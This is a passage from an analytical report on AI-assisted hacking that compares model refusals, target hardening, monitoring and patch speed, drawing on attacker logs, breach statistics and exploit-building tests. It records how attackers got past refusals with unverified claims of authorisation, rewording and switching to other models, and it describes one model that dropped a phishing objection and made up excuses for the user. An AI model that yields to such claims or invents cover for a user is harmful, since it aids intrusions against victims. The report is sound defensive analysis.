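The planning results deserve less weight than those in the middle column, because reading public pages and drafting a test plan does little harm in itself, and a model that helps isn't clearly making a mistake. The benchmark also covers only website flaws. Intruders do most of their damage in internal networks, which are harder to test this way.

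Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect a target before deciding whether to help. Agents would always refuse in the four sensitive areas and help freely with obvious practice systems, so the user's story would matter less in both cases. Jones and colleagues accept that most security work falls in between, where a model would still have to rely on what the user says.

### What attackers left behind

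Real attackers have done about as well with false claims as Erdem did with a true one. In one case, an intruder copied his AI agents onto a server he had broken into. The owner found them and gave the directory to OALABS, a group of security researchers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the directory held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker usually said he was doing authorised testing or security research. He gave vague instructions, and the agent found exposed services, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

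Claude blocked the attacker nine times and Codex blocked him once, or about one block per hundred sessions. He got around most of these by rewording his requests. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, a question that reveals the user's intent.

Accounts differ on how well those refusals held. Help Net Security reports that he eventually got a list of strategies, including extortion and selling access. *When the guardrails held and the attack still worked*, a blog post from the security vendor Mend.io about the same logs, reports that the agents refused to give him an explicit plan for profiting from stolen credentials, even when he pressed them. Both accounts could be right if he asked for the list and the plan separately. He already had the data by then, though there is no confirmation in the logs that he made any money. Mend.io adds that he used publicly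 known flaws and models a generation behind the best available, so he needed neither a zero-day nor a frontier model.

Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research arm, published an analysis of many such logs in August 2026. Attackers had left them exposed on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and most of the models were closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). An unsupported claim that the user owned the system or was allowed to test it was usually enough to get past refusals, and Talos found no elaborate tricks.

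One man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses taken from unrelated sources. The model correctly objected that his plan was close to phishing, but it dropped the objection after a single unverified claim that the recipients were former users of his own site. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted him.

Refusals had some effect in other cases. One operator was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model refused more often once it became clear that he was controlling nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. It had already provided the basic tool, but he didn't understand the code and needed help with every repair, so the refusals repeatedly delayed him. Several apparent novices looking for flaws in companies' websites were told to provide proof of authorisation.

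Refusals delayed one Spanish-speaking attacker but did not stop him. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help him attack apps inside the Telegram messaging service, then gave up and switched to a model without refusals. His agent went on to copy a database of more than 1,300 users.

Another user, a Portuguese speaker in Brazil, may have been doing some legitimate testing. The model refused to run one attack program for this user without written authorisation, but it helped build and run a password-guessing tool. The tool tried about 1.9 million passwords and none worked, so the site's passwords stopped this attempt where the model's refusals had not.

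Talos also found that novices ended up with crude tools they couldn't improve, while experienced attackers built effective ones. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so unskilled attackers are probably overrepresented.

### From one operator to automated campaigns

The best-known case predates all of these. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted the largely automated espionage campaign mentioned in the first section, run by a suspected state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source testing tools, and the model scanned networks, exploited flaws, stole credentials and decided what to do next. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Jones and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of an attacker readily convincing an agent that it was doing legitimate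 security testing.

Its method has since spread to many kinds of attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes state spies, extortion gangs and a lone hacktivist all working in a similar way. One espionage group included two undergraduates. Much of the necessary software, including the penetration-testing framework PentAGI, is now free to download.

PentAGI turned up again in October 2026, when the security start-up Straiker reported that a group it calls CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The system combined Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that the group passed off its requests as academic work, authorised tests or internal audits. If Claude or another model refused, the system switched to Kimi,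 and if Kimi also refused, it ran attack code the group had already written.

That arrangement illustrates the marginal-risk point from the first section. A refusal blocked a request but did not stop the attack. At most, it could push the group back to the tools it had before. How much the refusals helped depends on how much worse those tools were than the AI agents, which is unknown.

Coverage has made the campaign sound larger than the evidence allows. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* goes on to claim thefts from over 400 institutions, but 400 is the number of targets. Straiker, which sells AI security, hasn't said how many the group broke into or how much money it took. It found a database of 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, and The Information, a technology news outlet, checked records stolen from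 one institution. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) says the accusations and the scale of the damage still need independent confirmation.

### Delay, exposure and bans

Refusals look weak in these cases, but hosted models have other defences, including monitoring. Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds of getting past a refusal, but each one also gives monitoring another chance to catch them. If every request independently has a probability q of exposing the account, the chance that the account survives n requests is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 2%, an invented figure, the account would have about a 36% chance of surviving 50 requests and less than a 2% chance of surviving 200. An agent carrying out an intrusion can easily make 200 requests.

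Anthropic has banned many accounts for malicious cyber activity. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, reviewed 832 that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger group because there was enough detail to match their activity to the ATT&CK catalogue. About two-thirds of the account holders had used Claude to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network. That 6.5% had an average risk score nearly ten points above the whole group's, on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 100.

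The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more advanced operations, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. The rating measures how worrying an account's activity was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

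The review implies that the holders of all 832 accounts got far enough with Claude to leave a detailed record before the ban. A ban ends further help and can produce evidence for the police or victims, but it can't take back a program the model has already written.

Attackers can also use hosted models through other people's accounts. An API key lets a program use a hosted model on the key owner's account. In Anthropic's September report, the hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and members of an extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacker in the OALABS logs kept several stolen copies of Claude in his files. Bans are much less effective against these attackers, because they lose only a victim's account and can replace it cheaply. In Straiker's case, Infobae reports that Anthropic responded by revoking a compromised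 credential.

Anthropic no longer relies only on the model to decide what to refuse. Guru and colleagues report that its most capable models now have classifiers that block requests such as ransomware development as they arrive, and that it sends riskier work with legitimate uses through a verification programme for defenders. Checking who the customer is gets round the model's inability to confirm a contract, provided the person using the account is the one who passed the check.

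There is some evidence that tighter controls work. Every malicious cyber operation in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and the company found none on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. It also released Mythos partway through the period and only to a limited group, so many fewer people could misuse it. Attackers who could get what they needed from an older model also had little reason to try a better-guarded one.

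### The attackers who gave up

All the evidence from real intrusions comes from attackers who got past any refusals, so it can't show how many other people gave up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a break-in, 900 give up when it refuses, and 100 talk their way past the refusal and attack somebody. Researchers who later recover logs from some of the 100 would find that the refusals were easy to get round. They would find the same thing if only those 100 people had ever asked, even though refusals would then have stopped nobody instead of 90% of would-be attackers.

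The figure of one block per hundred sessions has the same weakness. It describes someone who had already learned which requests worked, so it can't show how a beginner would fare on a first attempt. The nearest thing to evidence on beginners is the Talos logs, in which novices were repeatedly asked for proof and some eventually got help by insisting.

Developers are better placed to fill the gap because they can see accounts that made one or two malicious requests and stopped after a refusal. Those accounts wouldn't settle the question, though, because someone who stops may have moved to another company's model. Anthropic's review can't help answer it because Guru and colleagues picked accounts with a detailed record of malicious activity, which a person who gives up after one refusal doesn't leave.

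## How far does the target's configuration decide whether an intrusion succeeds?

The user in Brazil whose 1.9 million password guesses all failed had a model that was willing to help. The user might have gotten in if even one password on that website had been common, but a more willing model would not have changed the result.

The argument that the target's configuration matters most generalises from individual cases. On this view, intruders mostly get in through stolen or weak credentials, services that shouldn't be exposed to the internet, and known flaws that the owner hasn't patched. AI speeds up the search for organisations with one of these openings, but an attacker whose model never refuses still needs a target that has one.

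### How intruders get in

Two large annual studies record how break-ins begin. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon, a US telecoms company, collects the records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the 2025 casework of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

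| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Used stolen or guessed credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Sent a deceptive message (phishing) | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deceived someone in a live exchange, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Took over a foothold from another intruder | not listed | 10% |

The two studies' categories don't match exactly, and Mandiant's percentages leave out cases in which it couldn't tell how the intruder got in. Still, software flaws and credentials together account for 44% of first steps in one study and 41% in the other, so saying that most intrusions begin that way is an overstatement.

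The claim that configuration decides whether an intrusion succeeds has more support if it covers the whole intrusion. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. The claim also has more support if "configuration" includes how an organisation's staff work. Mandiant describes a criminal group that phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to their multi-factor authentication. A help desk that grants such requests over the phone is part of how the system is run. But the claim becomes less informative as the definition of configuration broadens.

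The top row of the table also mixes flaws the owner could have fixed with flaws that had no fix yet. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were zero-days. At least four groups probably used one of them, in business software from SAP, before SAP issued a fix in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. Only those six depended on owners who hadn't installed the fix.

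Many organisations leave known flaws unfixed. Verizon checked more than 13,000 organisations for flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have already used. The organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Attackers exploited nearly half of the active flaws almost every day, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024.

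#### How much of this was due to AI?

So far, AI seems to have contributed little to these figures. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes their view that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". When attackers used AI to write malware, a median of 55 existing samples already did the same job.

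Verizon also compared its breaches with data on 793 attackers whom Anthropic had banned. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods those attackers asked Claude to help with, but its share of actual breaches has barely changed in years. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but phishing's share would also stay steady if AI had increased every kind of attack by the same proportion.

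Mandiant likewise doesn't consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". But both studies end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the attackers they cover had much weaker models than attackers have now.

#### From shares to risks

None of these percentages tells an owner how much a particular fault raises the risk of a break-in. That also depends on how common the fault is among organisations in general. If a share s of victims had the fault, and a share f of all organisations have it, then organisations with the fault are more at risk than the others by a factor of

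(s / f) ÷ ((1 − s) / (1 − f))

Verizon found that 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multi-factor authentication on a rented cloud platform. If 37% of cloud break-in victims also had one, the data would show no link between such accounts and break-ins. If, hypothetically, 60% of victims had one, organisations with such an account would be about 2.6 times as likely to be broken into as those without. Some of that difference would reflect other weaknesses, since an organisation that leaves an administrator account poorly protected has probably neglected other security measures.

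### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how one AI-assisted attacker fared against strong and weak targets. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and staff often use them to log in from home.

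Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker scanned the internet for devices whose management page was reachable from outside, then tried commonly reused passwords. Only passwords protected the accounts.

The firewalls' settings files contained staff passwords in recoverable form and a description of the network behind each device. The attacker used this information to get into internal networks, and in several organisations copied the full database of account credentials. In at least one, the most powerful administrator's password was weak or the same as one stored on the firewall. The attacker also targeted backup servers, a step that Amazon considers possible preparation for ransomware.

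Amazon could see all this because the attacker had left plans, victims' files and tools on an open server. It concluded that the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill, probably after money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for planning and for writing the tools. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked how to get into the remaining systems.

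Better-protected systems mostly defeated this attacker. The attacker's own notes show that attempts failed repeatedly because the owner had patched a service, closed a connection or was running a version the flaw didn't affect. For one victim, the attacker concluded that the important systems were "well-protected". The AI produced technically accurate commands, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't work out why something had failed or build an alternative, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

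The attacker's failures that Amazon describes are good evidence that ordinary precautions can stop someone who already has AI help. Amazon doesn't mention any model refusals, so these failures happened at the target. Amazon sells security services and recommends several in the same post, but the attacker had no reason to exaggerate the victims' defences in private notes.

The evidence has gaps, however. Amazon doesn't give the number of devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. Some organisations had several of the 600 devices, so the number of organisations is below 600. Most importantly, the attacker's inability to adapt partly protected the hardened victims. A model that can diagnose its own failures might have got further against the same systems.

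#### What happens when attackers move on

An attacker who avoids hardened firms may break into weaker ones instead. Suppose (with invented figures) that 200 of 1,000 firms are weak, that attacks succeed against 80% of weak firms and 5% of hardened ones, and that the attacker has time for 100 attacks. A quick scan shows which firms are weak, so the attacker picks 100 of them and breaks into 80. If half the weak firms fix their systems before the attacks, 100 weak firms remain, and the attacker still breaks into 80.

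If AI instead lets the attacker try all 1,000 firms, the attacker breaks into 200 before the improvement (160 weak, 40 hardened) and 125 after it (80 weak, 45 hardened). So hardening protects the firms that do it in both cases, but it reduces the total number of victims only when attackers can reach most of the weak ones. An attacker who can scan the whole internet for exposed firewalls is close to that point, so the number of weak targets matters more than it did when each attack took a person several days.

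### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, removes the effect of a human attacker's skill by having a model attack a simulated network on its own. Attacking its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant.

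The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives results for models from spring 2026. An early version of Mythos Preview took over the whole corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also succeeded in its best attempt, while older models such as GPT-4o stalled early. The later Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

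With only ten attempts per version, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. There is stronger evidence that a model can complete 32 consecutive steps at all. Under the simple formula from the first section, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps, a 60% chance of finishing implies a success rate of about 98.4% at an average step, and a 30% chance implies about 96.3%.

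By the same formula, one good control could greatly reduce the model's chance of finishing. If one of the 32 steps required a password that the model could obtain only half as often as before, the chance would fall from 60% to 30%. If a control stopped nine in ten attempts at that step, it would fall to 6%. Real networks often have more than one route to the same place, though, and the chance would fall much less if the model found a second route.

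#### Was anyone defending?

When AISI reported these results, it was still building harder tests with active defences. It had wanted more realistic ranges for some time. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described a move away from ready-made hacking challenges, partly because they represent monitoring poorly, and towards ranges with defensive tools. A tool that records suspicious activity does not provide an active defence unless a person or program acts on what it records.

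The absence of a defender matters more as an attack gets longer. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and throwing them out. The chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed is then 0.95³², or about 19%, so a model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would finish about 12% of the time. Even a fairly inattentive defender would therefore cut the success rate by about four-fifths, provided each step carries a separate chance of discovery.

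Real defenders are often slower than that. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, and only 52% of organisations first learned of the intrusion from their own staff or systems. An attack that takes an expert 20 hours could be over long before a typical intrusion is discovered.

The Spanish security firm Alias Robotics tested an active defence with the University of Naples Federico II and the simulation company CYBER RANGES. They put an automated defender into the simulated network to close connections and change access rules during the attack. The firm's paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that the attacking agents' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up.

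This test comes closest to changing the target while keeping the attacker the same, and the attackers' success ranged from never to more than half the time. It comes from a company that sells AI security products. Because the defender both changed the settings and responded to the intruder, the result doesn't separate the benefit of a well-configured network from the benefit of having someone watch it.

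None of the experiments described so far changes both the target's configuration and the model's refusals. David and Gervais compared official and altered models on the same tasks, Erdem ran four models against one deliberately weak server, and Alias Robotics varied the defence. Each fills in part of the two-by-two table from the first section. Combining their results would require assuming that refusals have the same effect on hardened and weak targets, which is one of the things the table is meant to test.

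### A fault AISI had missed

Most large systems have faults that nobody has noticed, and a fault does little harm while it goes unnoticed. If AI makes such faults easy to find, a network that was safe last year may be vulnerable this year without anyone having changed a setting. The argument so far doesn't account for this, because it treats a target's configuration as something fixed that an attacker either can or can't exploit.

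AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine, and tested whether a model could use that access to reach other people's data.

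AISI's staff tried three methods. They had a model read the platform's source code and report problems, ran a model as an autonomous agent inside the platform, and had a security researcher direct a model while approving each action. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious faults, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had claimed, and some described choices AISI had made on purpose. This method was the easiest to start, but it became the most labour-intensive because sorting through the reports took so much expert time.

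Both of the other methods found a previously unknown fault in how the platform kept its users apart. By chaining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review was unlikely to catch it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in fees, not counting staff time.

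#### What £150 changes

AISI's staff know more about security than most organisations' staff do, but they still missed a fault in their platform that took five steps to exploit. Many less careful organisations presumably have faults that take fewer steps, so their systems would be easier to break into.

The price of a search matters because it is small compared with what a break-in can earn. Suppose, for illustration, that one organisation in 20 has a comparable fault and that each search costs £150 whether or not it finds anything. An attacker then spends about £3,000 per fault found. Verizon reports that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that the median payment among those who did was $139,875. If we use that median as the average payment, a successful ransomware attack earns about $43,000 on average. Even if only one organisation in 100 had such a fault, which would raise the cost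 to £15,000 per fault, the searches would pay for themselves.

This leaves out the cost of getting the first foothold, which AISI granted, and of turning access into a ransom. AISI's people also knew their own platform and could choose where to look. But in a year or two, the same search will probably cost no more in model fees than AISI paid.

Attackers may have started to use AI this way. Guru and colleagues found that banned Claude users mostly wanted help preparing attacks, and rarely used Claude to tamper with cloud systems or the directories that hold a company's accounts. But over the year they studied, requests related to building tools fell by 12%, while requests related to listing the accounts on a system, which an intruder does after getting in, rose by 8.9%.

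#### Searching leaves traces

According to The Decoder, the security firm XBOW found that many faults appear only in how a system is configured, in the outside software it relies on, or in how individually secure parts work together. In XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview, losing access to the running system reduced the model's performance more than losing the source code, even when the fault was entirely in the code. A model that looks for faults in a running system has to interact with it, which gives defenders something to detect.

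Whether defenders notice an intrusion depends on the monitoring they have installed. During AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system didn't report any of the autonomous agent's activity. More advanced monitoring, which included a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. Many organisations probably have something closer to the basic system. So even when AI has made a fault easy to find, exploiting it unnoticed may still be hard in a well-monitored network, though it is easy in a poorly monitored one.

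Owners can also run the same search before attackers do. Unlike outsiders, they have the source code, permission to test at leisure, and someone to ask whether a strange setting is deliberate. AISI found and fixed its fault, and no attacker is reported to have gained anything from it.

But owners often take a long time to fix faults after finding them. Verizon tracked weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems, and it took almost eight months for half of these faults to disappear. For missing second login checks, which are easier to recognise and fix, it took about a month. An organisation that depends on such a supplier can't fix the supplier's settings itself, and by Verizon's count, third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier.

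Permissions take so long to fix partly because it's hard to tell which ones are excessive. An account may look over-privileged until someone removes a right and a nightly payroll job stops working. If a model lists 50 questionable permissions, the owner still has to work out which 45 the business needs. AISI's engineers ran into this problem when they checked the models' reports on the source code.

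Fear of a break-in seems to make organisations secure their accounts faster. In 2024, intruders used stolen logins to raid customers of the data-storage company Snowflake, and many of the affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication. In Verizon's latest figures, 14% of organisations still had a Snowflake administrator account without it, compared with 37% for general cloud platforms.

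## Does a well-configured target hold when AI finds flaws in the software itself?

An owner who fixes every fault described so far still depends on the makers of the browser, firewall and web server to repair flaws in those products. The argument for configuration is weaker here, because models have become good at the slow, specialised work of turning a flaw into a working attack program, or exploit.

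### How a fix gives away the flaw

When programmers fix a flaw, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what changed and work out what was wrong. For open-source software such as Mozilla's Firefox browser, the changed lines can appear in a public code repository weeks before the corrected browser reaches users. Attackers studying closed software such as Windows have to wait for the update and then compare compiled files, which are much harder to read.

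The patch gap therefore has two parts. The first runs from when a fix becomes visible until the vendor releases the corrected program, and during it the owner has nothing to install. The second runs from release to installation and is mostly the owner's responsibility. Verizon's figures on slow patching mainly describe the second part.

Suppose an exploit is ready E days after the fix becomes visible, and the fix reaches a system after U days. The system is then exposed for

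max(0, U − E)

days. For a long time E was large. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, recall that the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. They also cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. An owner who updated within two weeks was usually safe from attacks of this kind.

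### Anthropic's test on published fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much models have shortened E. They used 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Half had been public for at least 19 days before Mozilla released a browser containing them. The models received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no access to the internet or to Mozilla's private bug reports.

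A model first had to trigger the flaw, which meant crashing the old engine but not the new one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that took control of the program and read a secret file. In a second experiment, the models worked on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without source code.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine: flaws triggered (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
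| Firefox engine: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: flaws triggered (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: exploits giving full control | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.5, an older model, triggered only two of the Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. At the median gap of 19 days, an attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit has about 18.5 days to use it before the corrected browser exists, while one who needs two weeks has five days.

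The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Owners who use these ratings to decide which updates can wait may be postponing the wrong ones.

The experiments don't quite support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon, "with no specialized expertise". Anthropic's specialists chose the flaws, built the environment that checked the models' work, and tested the company's public models with safeguards off. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine.

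The Firefox exploits were also only part of an attack, because the test used the engine alone. The full browser runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few rights. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker has to combine a flaw that takes over this process with another that escapes from it.

### Six Firefox releases, and Chrome

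In autumn 2026 Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose refusals Anthropic had found easy to remove, against the whole Firefox browser. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the experiment in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The researchers told the model which Firefox release to attack and gave it the public code changes made since then. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes, build an exploit, escape the sandbox and read a file on the computer of a user who had only opened a web page.

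GLM-5.3 exploited all six Firefox releases issued between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000. People who installed every update on the day it came out were still vulnerable.

Mozilla had already moved from monthly to roughly weekly point releases. A weekly schedule removes the exposure to an attacker who needs two weeks, but if a fix becomes visible a week before release, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours still has five to six and a half days to use the flaw. Faster releases help, but to regain the protection it had when attackers were slower, the vendor would have to cut the time between a fix becoming visible and its release to a day or two.

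The six successes are less independent than they look, because the model escaped the sandbox through the same previously unknown flaw, which it found afresh each time. The attacks were therefore part N-day and part zero-day. Mozilla fixed the unknown flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 could find another way out of the sandbox. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) also cautions that Epoch worked in a specially prepared environment, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could repeat the attack.

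The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox exploit. This is good evidence that well-built software can hold out against a capable model whose refusals are no obstacle, but the result covers only one model. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati's July post for the security firm Hacktron, describes how the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used recent public fixes to attack Chrome. In three days, with a few nudges from him, it built an exploit for the part of the browser that displays pages. Two other models got stuck. An attacker would still have needed a way out of Chrome's process sandbox.

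On 29 October, Mozilla announced its response to faster attacks. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla will stagger some fixes by layer of defence, so that flaws in the page process and the sandbox are less often visible at the same time. It also keeps some of its tests for repaired flaws private until users have the fix, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. These measures make it harder to build an exploit chain from published fixes. They wouldn't have hidden the sandbox flaw that GLM-5.3 used, since no published fix pointed to it.

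Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is nonetheless optimistic about the longer run. It argues that attackers have had the advantage because finding flaws was expensive and they needed only one, but that defenders can find and fix every flaw if AI makes them all cheap to find. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) reports that Firefox 159 fixed another 167 flaws, including 13 that allowed an escape from the sandbox, 12 of which Mozilla's own staff had found. Mozilla now counts each memory flaw separately, so comparing the totals for different releases doesn't show whether fewer flaws remain. But the flaw GLM-5.3 kept finding had survived months of AI-assisted searching by a well-staffed security team, which much widely used software doesn't have.

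### PHP2Shell: millions of attempts, few confirmed break-ins

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which supports its development, had known about an underlying fault since 2024 but couldn't find a way to attack or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began examining PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, under an OpenAI programme for defenders. By 11 August a Calif researcher had found an exploitable flaw. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found another.

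The two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, concern how PHP handles memory after an error. They could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, even if the owner's website code was sound. The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core. Details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP developers released the fix on the 21st, a day earlier than planned.

Tom's Hardware raises the possible objection that, without AI, perhaps nobody would ever have exploited the flaws. OpenAI answers that attackers will eventually get similar tools, so defenders should use the time before then. The company has an interest in that view, but the speed of events gives it some support. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the announcement, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details so early.

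TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the fix, tens of thousands within an hour of disclosure, and eventually millions. Some public bodies in Europe took their websites offline as a precaution.

Confirmed break-ins were far rarer. Hacktron reports that Wiz had seen no complete, successful PHP2Shell attack in its own monitoring data. The main reason is that an exploit has to match the server's memory layout, which depends on the PHP version, how it was compiled, which extensions it loads and what application runs on it. Most attempts probably used code that could not have worked on the targeted server, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the danger. The number of confirmed break-ins is an undercount, since it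 leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

#### Twenty-four firewalls

The best-documented successes were against firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose administration page runs on PHP. Dream, a cybersecurity company, recovered the attackers' logs and tools. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that the attackers found about 19,000 of the firewalls on the internet, identified the software version on about 5,000, and narrowed their list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. On 23 and 24 October they broke into 24 of these.

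Firewalls running the same software version are nearly identical, which favoured the attackers because they could prepare on copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that they built memory profiles for nine versions. Even so, only about one attempt in ten worked. A Dream executive told Cybernews, in *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, that most failures were timeouts.

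On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only installed a way to return later. The other two belonged to one organisation affiliated with the US government. One stopped responding, and the attackers used the other to reach the internal network, where they took over a firewall management server and stole account credentials.

Dream suspects the attackers are a group linked to China. It found Claude Code on their machines, along with hacking tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, and human specialists could have written it.

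### Adapting an exploit to a new server

In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, Hacktron tested whether models could do the adaptation that most attackers apparently couldn't. It gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server, which ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The models could reach the server only through web requests.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
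|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |

The closed models did clearly better, but the test is small. If all five models were equally good and two happened to succeed, there would be a one-in-ten chance that those two were the closed ones. Hacktron works with OpenAI to find flaws in OpenAI's systems, so it isn't a neutral judge, although an Anthropic model came first.

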